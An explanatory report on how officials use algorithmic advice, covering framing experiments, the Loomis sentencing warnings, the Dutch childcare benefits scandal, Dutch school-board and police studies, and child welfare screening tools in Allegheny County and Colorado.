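*Designing Human-AI Systems* (Sánchez Olszewski, 2024) also found, in a hiring experiment with 750 people, that wording the AI's recommendation positively or negatively made no significant difference to participants' decisions. The paper's example of such a pair is a 90% chance of hiring someone worse than this candidate, or a 10% chance of hiring someone at least as good. Giving the AI a human-like character made participants significantly less likely to agree with it.

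Labels such as "high risk" also hide how much the evidence should change a person's mind. Suppose a system flags 60% of violent calls and 20% of harmless ones. A flag is then three times as likely on a violent call, so it should triple the odds of violence, raising a 10% chance to 25%. A dispatcher who sees only the label cannot do this calculation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) concludes from an experiment with qualitative AI advice that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength. The experiment does not show that percentages would solve the problem. Labels can also exaggerate small differences, as they did for Kentucky's judges at the line between low and moderate risk.

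The way an adviser is described also affects whether people follow its advice. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) changed only the descriptions of a human adviser and an algorithm, and this reversed which one participants followed more. Participants favoured whichever sounded more competent. An agency that calls its software an expert system may therefore make people more likely to follow the advice without improving it.

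### The warning in State v. Loomis

If a confident description makes people rely on a system, a warning might make them more careful. Wisconsin's highest court required such a warning after Eric Loomis challenged his sentence. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using a tool with a secret method violated his right to a fair process.

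Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State v. Loomis*, wrote for the court that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and should carry five cautions:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
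- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give the scores. It upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

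*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the cautions work. According to a summary by the research network Max Planck Law, 878 Americans with jury experience made bail decisions in fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simpler language and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

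Participants followed the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy. But they rejected the advice more often when it was more accurate, so the warning made their decisions worse. The participants were not judges, whose experience might help them use a warning better.

In Vicente and Matute's cell-sorting task, by contrast, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors. In a second experiment with 198 people, errors on the misleading samples fell from about 30% to 17%. The results probably differ because participants who doubted the AI could look at the picture again to see which colour predominated, whereas people assessing a defendant can't check whether that person will commit a crime. Even with the easier task, a third experiment found that people who had both the AI and a warning made more errors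 than people who had no AI.

### Whether the result holds in newer experiments

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Adam's comparison of recommendations and flags with a current language model, but several have tested parts of it with other systems and tasks.

A later hiring experiment also found that biased recommendations can sway people who show little bias on their own. Participants followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). This differs from selective adherence because the bias came from the advice.

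The case for less prescriptive advice is weaker. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI, which was not a language model, recommended one treatment, listed two or three options to consider, or listed one to three options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

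| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although no group differed significantly from physicians without advice. Poor recommendations drew some physicians towards poor treatments, but others slightly changed the recommended amount of fluid or of a drug that raises blood pressure, and these adjusted plans were often optimal. One physician reported spending longer on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

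Adam's participants could not adjust a recommendation in this way, since they could only send the police or medical help. Many official decisions are also binary, but a caseworker who can vary the length of a sanction or the terms of a repayment is more like the physicians. The sepsis experiment also did not test a purely descriptive flag, because "options to avoid" is still advice about what to do.

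Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to making that comparison. They gave 35 medical providers a limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI showed either a summary of the patient's information or the summary plus a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong. Providers made more correct decisions with the recommendation than without any AI, while the summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. The two kinds of support did not differ significantly, but 35 people may be too few to reveal a difference.

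Rewording a recommendation may matter less than deciding whether to make one. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) tested recommendations to jobseekers presented as direct advice, as a report of what similar people do, and with a reminder about common biases in job search. The three versions had very similar effects. The recipients were jobseekers, not officials, but the result suggests that an agency cannot expect much from softening the tone if it still recommends the same action.

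These experiments support using flags when an agency has reason to distrust its system and its officials can judge the case themselves, but not as a general rule. The trauma providers made better decisions with recommendations, even though a few of the recommendations were wrong.

Unlike GPT-2's fixed messages, the advice from current language models can change with the wording of the question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models high-stakes decisions with identical probabilities, worded as gains or as losses. The category of the recommendation changed in 32.4% of the sets of equivalent questions, although switches between yes and no were rare. In matched repeats, first converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the changes to 6.7%. Two caseworkers who describe the same risk differently could therefore receive different advice, even before the wording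 of that advice affects their decisions.

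## Experiments with Dutch civil servants after the childcare benefits scandal

The wording of AI advice influences officials, but they may also follow advice more readily when it fits their own beliefs about the people in the files. Researchers had tested this on Dutch citizens and were preparing to test civil servants when a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The tax authority had used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against parents, and officials had checked the flagged applications by hand.

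### How the risk model selected parents

The Dutch childcare benefit, which began in 2005, covers part of the cost of formal childcare for about 583,000 households. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims afterwards, which leaves it open to abuse. According to the data protection regulator's report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), the tax authority focused increasingly on fraud from 2011, partly because of political choices. Pressure to tackle fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home.

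In 2013 the tax authority introduced its risk classification model, which scored applications for the risk of inaccuracies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and that people without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change how it weighed applications without being reprogrammed. The tax authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and investigated them, much as if it suspected them of fraud.

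Officials who reviewed a selected application could ask the parents for more evidence, but they could not see which facts had produced the score. An official who did not know that nationality had raised a score could hardly discount that effect. The model's scores also determined which applications got staff time, so reviewers saw few ordinary files to compare with the flagged ones.

Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, compare the Dutch case with Michigan, where an automated fraud system led the unemployment agency to dismiss about a third of the staff who dealt directly with citizens. The Dutch tax authority reorganised more gradually, but they conclude that its officials' work changed radically and that this led to faulty decisions. They also cite earlier research suggesting that officials may choose whatever they expect a superior or the system to confirm.

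### Harm from the law and from staff

The size of the debts came from how the tax authority and the highest administrative court read the law, not from the model. Until October 2019, both held that parents were entitled to the full benefit or to nothing. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers €8,000 and the parents owe €2,000. If the parents pay only €1,500, their payment and the benefit together cover 95% of the cost, and a proportionate rule would reclaim 5% of the benefit, or €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the whole €8,000. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature could also have severe consequences, and that parents had to repay immediately in a lump sum.

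Staff and managers did further damage. Employees looked up applicants' nationalities, including second nationalities, when they investigated organised fraud. The tax authority consistently refused to tell parents which information was wrong or which evidence was missing. It also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim money even when an accusation was wrong.

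Without the model, officials would still have checked some applications, and parents with small mistakes would still have lost the whole benefit. The model affected which parents this was likely to happen to. A proportionate recovery rule would have left the discrimination in place but made it far less ruinous. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

Official inquiries criticised each of these parts. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the tax authority's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later found that the authority had deliberately crossed the limits of enforcement. In July 2020 the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens identified three unlawful uses of nationality: keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, using nationality to score applications in the model, and using it to search for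 organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the government resigned a month later. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, confirmed having accepted the regulator's conclusions.

### The school board experiments

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments, two with citizens and one with civil servants. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. They had to choose which teacher's contract to end. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens do sometimes make such decisions.

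For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told a random subset of participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that human consultants had. Both groups read that the predictions were 95% accurate. The scores were always 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with a 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to trust. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with a 4 counted as following the score.

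This design tests automation bias more directly than comparing people who receive advice with people who don't. Participants saw evidence against the advice, and including a score from human consultants allowed the experiment to test whether they trusted a machine more than a person.

| Date and participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020, 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
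| March 2020, 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021, 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants, while neither group of citizens treated the two sources significantly differently. In every group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

The experiments do not rule out a modest automation bias among citizens. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the two samples, the estimate was compatible with anything between a slight fall in adherence to the algorithm and a rise from 10.5% to about 15%. Participants may also have ignored the scores because, unlike written evaluations, they came without reasons.

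Overriding the score also took no extra effort, whereas staff in the Polish job centres had to type a justification to change a profile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took more work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The school board results are therefore weak evidence of how an official would act with hundreds of files and a form to complete for every override.

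### What changed with the teacher's surname

In the March 2020 and February 2021 experiments, the researchers also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. This analysis covers only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent. The table shows how many of them dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

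| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is the evidence for selective adherence. Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, dismissing her in 5.0% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one.

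The citizens' result is fragile because it rests on about 47 dismissals in one group and 35 in the other, and it is statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. Most of the gap between the groups came from participants who saw the consultants' score. Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between these two gaps, so they treat selective adherence as common to both kinds of advice. The data support the claim that an algorithm does not worsen the bias more than they support the claim that people follow algorithms selectively.

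The design also cannot separate prejudice from selective adherence, because the teacher named El Amrani always had the lowest score. A participant who would have dismissed her whatever her score looks the same as one who found a low score more believable because of her name. Telling them apart would require a version in which she scored well.

Studies from American courts are consistent with the citizens' result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky found that judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. In experiments by Green and Chen in 2019, lay participants relied more on an algorithm when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Stevenson's finding is the most relevant here because she studied officials making real decisions.

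### Why the civil servants responded differently

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the government resigned. When asked, 63% said they knew that public bodies used algorithms, and 33% of all participants gave the scandal as an example. Among the 498 who had not known this, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, but the difference was not significant.

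That comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. As in the hotline experiment, the lack of a significant result in one small group does not prove that the group differed from the rest. The comparison also concerns distrust of algorithms, so it does not show that the scandal changed how participants treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

Civil servants might instead have learned to set prejudice aside through their training. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated public officials. But they have no survey of civil servants from before the scandal to compare with their results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives the training explanation some support. It compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias and that its trust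 in AI more closely matched the AI's reliability. The study links this to training, although people who choose a military career may differ from the public in other ways. It also concerned automation bias rather than ethnic stereotypes.

The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should give. They belonged to a panel run by a government-owned research programme, and that month they would have easily recognised a question about a teacher called El Amrani as one about discrimination. The researchers promised anonymity, but participants may not have trusted that promise. They were more lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than towards the other teacher. Either a sincere effort to avoid discrimination or a wish to look fair could explain this, but only a sincere effort is likely to carry over to decisions that nobody is studying.

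Differences between the samples explain less. The civil servants were older, with an average age of 55, and 71% had higher education, compared with about half of the citizens. Only 28.5% were women, but age, sex and education did not significantly change how citizens responded to the surname. All the civil servants saw the version in which the low-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation, while some citizens saw one in which her evaluation was mixed. That could explain why civil servants followed the scores less often overall, but not why the effect of the surname reversed.

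The scandal is a plausible cause, but the experiment cannot distinguish greater awareness from a wish to look fair. Repeating the experiment after public attention had faded would help, as would comparing officials' real decisions before and after January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc say they don't know how long any effect would last.

### Police officers and escape routes

A few months later, in May and June 2021, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested whether professional judgement affects trust in AI in the same way that stereotypes might. In total, 124 Dutch police officers completed 294 scenarios. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose which of two places to go to, to help seal off the area. A simulated AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the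 offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

The researchers had interviewed other officers about which place police would normally prefer. Cash machine robbers, for instance, usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without a short reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

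| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Against police intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with police intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Police officers trusted recommendations significantly more when they matched the officers' intuition. Explanations had no significant effect. They may have raised trust slightly when the advice was surprising, but the sample was too small to establish this.

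Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already think, and that AI does not overturn their intuition. The first conclusion has modest support. Officers rated their trust in even the unexpected recommendations above the midpoint of 4. Officers with higher trust were more likely to follow the advice, but the paper estimates that the trust gap of about 0.4 points corresponds to only about 10% higher odds of following it. The second conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers excluded the group that received no recommendation, so the results do not show how many officers would have gone to the other place without the AI.

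Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own view is also not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the better of two places 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the officer would be wrong to trust the system's advice equally in both situations.

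Workplace rules can matter more than an officer's own view. Selten and colleagues cite research by Meijer and others on similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany. Dutch police treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could not depart as easily from its recommendations.

### Discretion and felt accountability

Officials may also check advice less carefully if they feel less answerable for the result. *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation* (*Government Information Quarterly*, 2026) tested this in an experiment on street-level officials with 399 respondents. It measured three parts of this felt accountability: whether officials expect to have to explain a decision, whether they think the people asking are entitled to an explanation, and whether they think those people know enough to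 judge it.

AI assistance lowered felt accountability, mainly by weakening officials' expectation that they would have to explain themselves. According to the study, reduced discretion is a key reason, because officials who feel they have less choice also feel less responsible for the result. Researchers can randomly assign AI assistance but not the feeling of having a choice, so the evidence that reduced discretion lowers accountability is weaker than the evidence that AI assistance does.

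The experiment also tested gender representation, the idea that officials may serve citizens of their own gender better or feel more responsible towards them. Gender representation worsened the decline in felt accountability instead of offsetting it. An agency therefore cannot assume that a more representative workforce will make up for the effect of the software.

These results make the school board findings less encouraging. Civil servants there overrode the algorithm almost every time, but each made only one decision, and the choice was plainly theirs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more if they work with reliable systems for long periods, as pilots do. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests instead that training and familiarity can help people use AI safely. Only a study that follows officials over months of use could settle this, and the effect probably depends on whether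 the training includes cases in which the system is wrong.

### When the reviewer shares the system's bias

Agencies add a human reviewer hoping the person will catch the system's mistakes. In the police example, agreement between officer and system was reassuring because their mistakes were unrelated. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time, so the second opinion adds nothing. This could easily happen, since a model trained on an agency's past decisions can learn its staff's prejudices.

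When reviewers partly share an AI system's bias, their review can look effective while it widens inequality. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 100 honest claimants from a minority and 50 from an equally large group of majority claimants. The table shows how many would still be under suspicion after each of two kinds of review.

| | Minority claimants | Majority claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged by the system | 100 | 50 |
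| Still suspected if reviewers clear 80% of each group | 20 | 10 |
| Still suspected if reviewers clear 40% of the minority and 80% of the majority | 60 | 10 |

Honest minority claimants were twice as likely as others to be under suspicion before the biased reviewers examined the cases, and are six times as likely afterwards. The total number of overrides does not reveal this increase, because these reviewers still clear 80 of the 150 people. Even the fair reviewers leave the ratio at two to one.

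Selten and colleagues point out that the same tendency limits what a fair system can achieve. Fair recommendations will often contradict biased officials, who may reject them for that reason. Evidence from the United States suggests that officials sometimes follow advice they would not have chosen, but that agencies should not count on it. Kentucky's judges became considerably more lenient when a law recommended it, but immigration officers overrode most recommendations to release people and almost none to detain them.

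Agencies can look for a shared bias by comparing override rates between groups and checking a random sample of cases that the system did not flag. Selten and colleagues argue for organisational safeguards, because individual officials cannot be the only check on a system's quality. Amnesty International wants binding human rights assessments before and during a system's use, independent oversight, and a ban on using nationality or ethnicity to score people for fraud risk.

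Outside oversight worked in the Dutch case, but slowly. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about nationality data in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of its benefits department corrected that statement in April 2019, and the regulator published its findings in July 2020.

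## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Like the Dutch officials who checked flagged benefit applications, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score but not the facts that raised it. However, they can read the family's records and speak to the person who reported the family. They have kept much of their discretion and used it to correct some of the tool's mistakes. It is harder to establish whether their corrections made children safer.

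### From the hotline call to the score

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline that teachers, relatives and others call when they suspect abuse or neglect. A call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in county databases and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most others, the county can choose to investigate ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out").

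Since August 2016, screeners have also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records of earlier child welfare reports, crime, and mental health and addiction treatment. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which combined two predictions: the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the call, and the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated.

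Each prediction became a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, and workers saw only the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the family. For example, if one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15. The county replaced this version in November 2018. The county's Department of Human Services now describes the tool as estimating the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

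The score is a prediction, but at the top of the scale it becomes a recommendation. In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more for any child made the call a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still dismiss the call after documenting a reason, but a call screener could not. In the data that Cheng and colleagues used, 29% of children had this mark, and supervisors dismissed the reports on 21% of those children. By comparison, Polish caseworkers changed about 1% of jobseeker profiles in the early years of their system.

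### When the tool showed wrong scores

For almost a year and a half after the tool's launch, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so the tool could overlook a family's earlier contact with the agency. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, identified the affected inputs by recalculating them and comparing the results with the values the tool had used at the time. This gave them two scores for each call, the one workers saw and the one they should have seen. The two were usually equal or close. Giving workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, so the fault provided rare evidence of how workers respond to such scores in real decisions.

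The researchers studied 11,802 calls in which workers could choose whether to investigate. The county investigated about 45% of them both before and after the launch, but it chose different families. Among cases whose corrected score reached the mandatory level, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, which shows that workers were using the tool.

Workers did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the fault had wrongly pushed to that level, and they would have investigated some of those anyway. The 66% includes the wrongly marked cases, so the rate for correctly marked ones must have been somewhat higher.

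Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases if the corrected score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They investigated cases whose corrected score was at the mandatory level about equally often whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low. They adjusted for scores that were too high only in the top band, so they protected children from the fault better than they protected families from needless investigations.

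The most likely explanation is that workers could open the same records that the tool had misread. This is good evidence that they checked the files, but weaker evidence that they judge danger better than a working model, because a "correct" score in the study is the one the model would have produced from the right data. Later decisions give some support to the workers' judgment. Among investigated families in the 11–15 band, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others. But a county social worker made that decision too, probably with much of the same information.

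Many of these workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the tool's scores more closely than did those of senior colleagues who had decided cases without it. An agency with high staff turnover could therefore gradually lose the people best able to notice the tool's faults.

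### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of automatically investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. In their original results, the automatic policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points when workers made the decisions using the tool.

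In April 2022, county staff told the researchers that their dataset was the wrong one and contained errors in how it identified individual children. The staff sent a new dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. The table shows the share of children investigated according to each version.

| Who decides | Original data: Black / white | Gap | Corrected data: Black / white | Gap |
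|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% | 11.3 points | 50.5% / 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% | 9.0 points | 50.2% / 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 71.0% / 51.0% | 20.0 points | 67.9% / 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the correction, but the comparison is less even than it was because, in the corrected data, the county would have investigated 58% of children by following the tool alone, while the workers investigated about 47%. Under a stricter rule of investigating only the mandatory cases, the county would have investigated far fewer families than the workers did, but there would still have been a gap of 11.7 points between Black children (32.5%) and white children (20.8%).

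The corrected figures also show that the gap hardly changed when the tool was introduced. But a later study, Rittenhouse (2026), found that the tool reduced differences between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. The two results are compatible because Rittenhouse compared workers with and without the tool, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers to the tool acting alone. Workers may be fairer than the tool alone, and also somewhat fairer with its help than without it.

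The need for protection may differ between groups, so a racial gap does not by itself prove discrimination. The accuracy figures also don't show whose decisions were better. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. The researchers counted an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Investigating a family makes removal more likely, so the decision to investigate can help cause the outcome used to judge it right. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

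### What workers knew that the data lacked

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers often disagreed with a score because the data left out something they knew about the caller's motive or the family's current circumstances.

Repeated reports, for instance, can raise a family's score, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved may conclude that two separated parents are reporting each other during a custody dispute. Workers called these "retaliation reports". In another case, the score seemed high because the calculation included the child's father, who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers overrode that score.

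Information about a family's current situation could also lead workers to investigate despite a low score. In one such case, the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers decided to investigate.

Workers also judged whether an old fact still mattered. One screener discounted a parent's criminal record after seeing ten years without further offences and other signs that the parent's life had changed. Another worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." This may help explain how workers narrowed the racial gap without aiming to. If Black families have more entries in the county's records, discounting the irrelevant ones will lower their assessed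 risk more often.

The interviews show what workers considered, but not whether they were right, because the researchers did not follow the children afterwards. A parent in a custody dispute may be reporting real abuse. Workers also misunderstood parts of the tool. For example, they thought that reports with more people on them scored higher, although in the model more children lowered the score. The county had told workers little about how scores were calculated, to prevent them from manipulating the scores. Workers tried to work out the calculation by guessing scores in advance, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative.

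Some disagreements were about the purpose of screening. Workers mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted outcomes over the next two years. A teenager from a family with a long history could have a high score even when the only complaint was truancy. A supervisor who dismissed that report might accept the prediction but think it irrelevant to the screening decision.

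Some workers said they occasionally accepted a high score against their better judgement. One supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Supervisors had to write an explanation when they overrode a mandatory screen-in, and an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Workers also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up expecting the county to act on their feedback. The override rate therefore understates how often workers thought a score was wrong.

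### A randomised trial in Colorado

Most of the bail judges in one US city made worse choices when they overrode an algorithm, so evidence that child welfare workers depart from scores for sensible reasons does not show that children benefit. The best evidence on what happens to children comes from *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a trial of a similar tool with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

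Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided unanimously whether to investigate. The tool again gave a score from 1 to 20, this time for the risk that the agency would remove the child within two years. It based the score on the family's history and did not use the new allegation. The researchers randomly assigned families either to a group whose scores the team could see or to a control group with no scores. Teams could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, whereas Swiss job caseworkers had mostly left their predictions unopened.

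Grimon and Mills measured harm from statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's decisions. They combined six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergencies, into a harm index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available than for the control group. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, though this result was slightly less certain.

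The evidence is encouraging but inconclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the reductions was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial but had not specified how to combine them. They found no significant change in later reports to the agency or in removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

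With the tool, teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The benefit did not come from following the scores, since teams investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool and did not investigate more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% in the control group. Teams that saw scores also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past gave teams more time to think about the current report. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, which fits this explanation.

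The trial could not test the algorithm deciding alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better alone than the teams using it did, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving workers a score than for the claim that workers with a score outperform automation.

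The results on race are even less certain. In the control group, teams investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, and this difference largely disappeared when teams could see the scores. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison had only 23.

Colorado's teams had no mandatory screen-ins, so the trial did not test Allegheny's default. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the scores, and 0.1 above when they could. A default might therefore catch children whom unaided workers would miss, but add little once workers have the score and use it well.

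### Criticisms and the county's replies

Many objections to the tool concern the records it uses. Families who rely on public services appear in more of these records than families who pay for help privately. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research arguing that agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, and that tools such as Allegheny's absorb those biases. The outcome the tool predicts, a child's removal from home, raises a similar problem because it reflects what an agency and a court decided and is only an indirect sign of maltreatment.

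Critics also worry that a county short of money might eventually let the tool decide. Cheng and colleagues attribute this worry to Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who has written about automated welfare, and to the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, a campaign group. County leaders replied that they never use the tool to automate decisions completely. The studies of overrides support that reply for the years they cover. However, the pressure workers described shows that an agency can limit their judgement without removing their authority.

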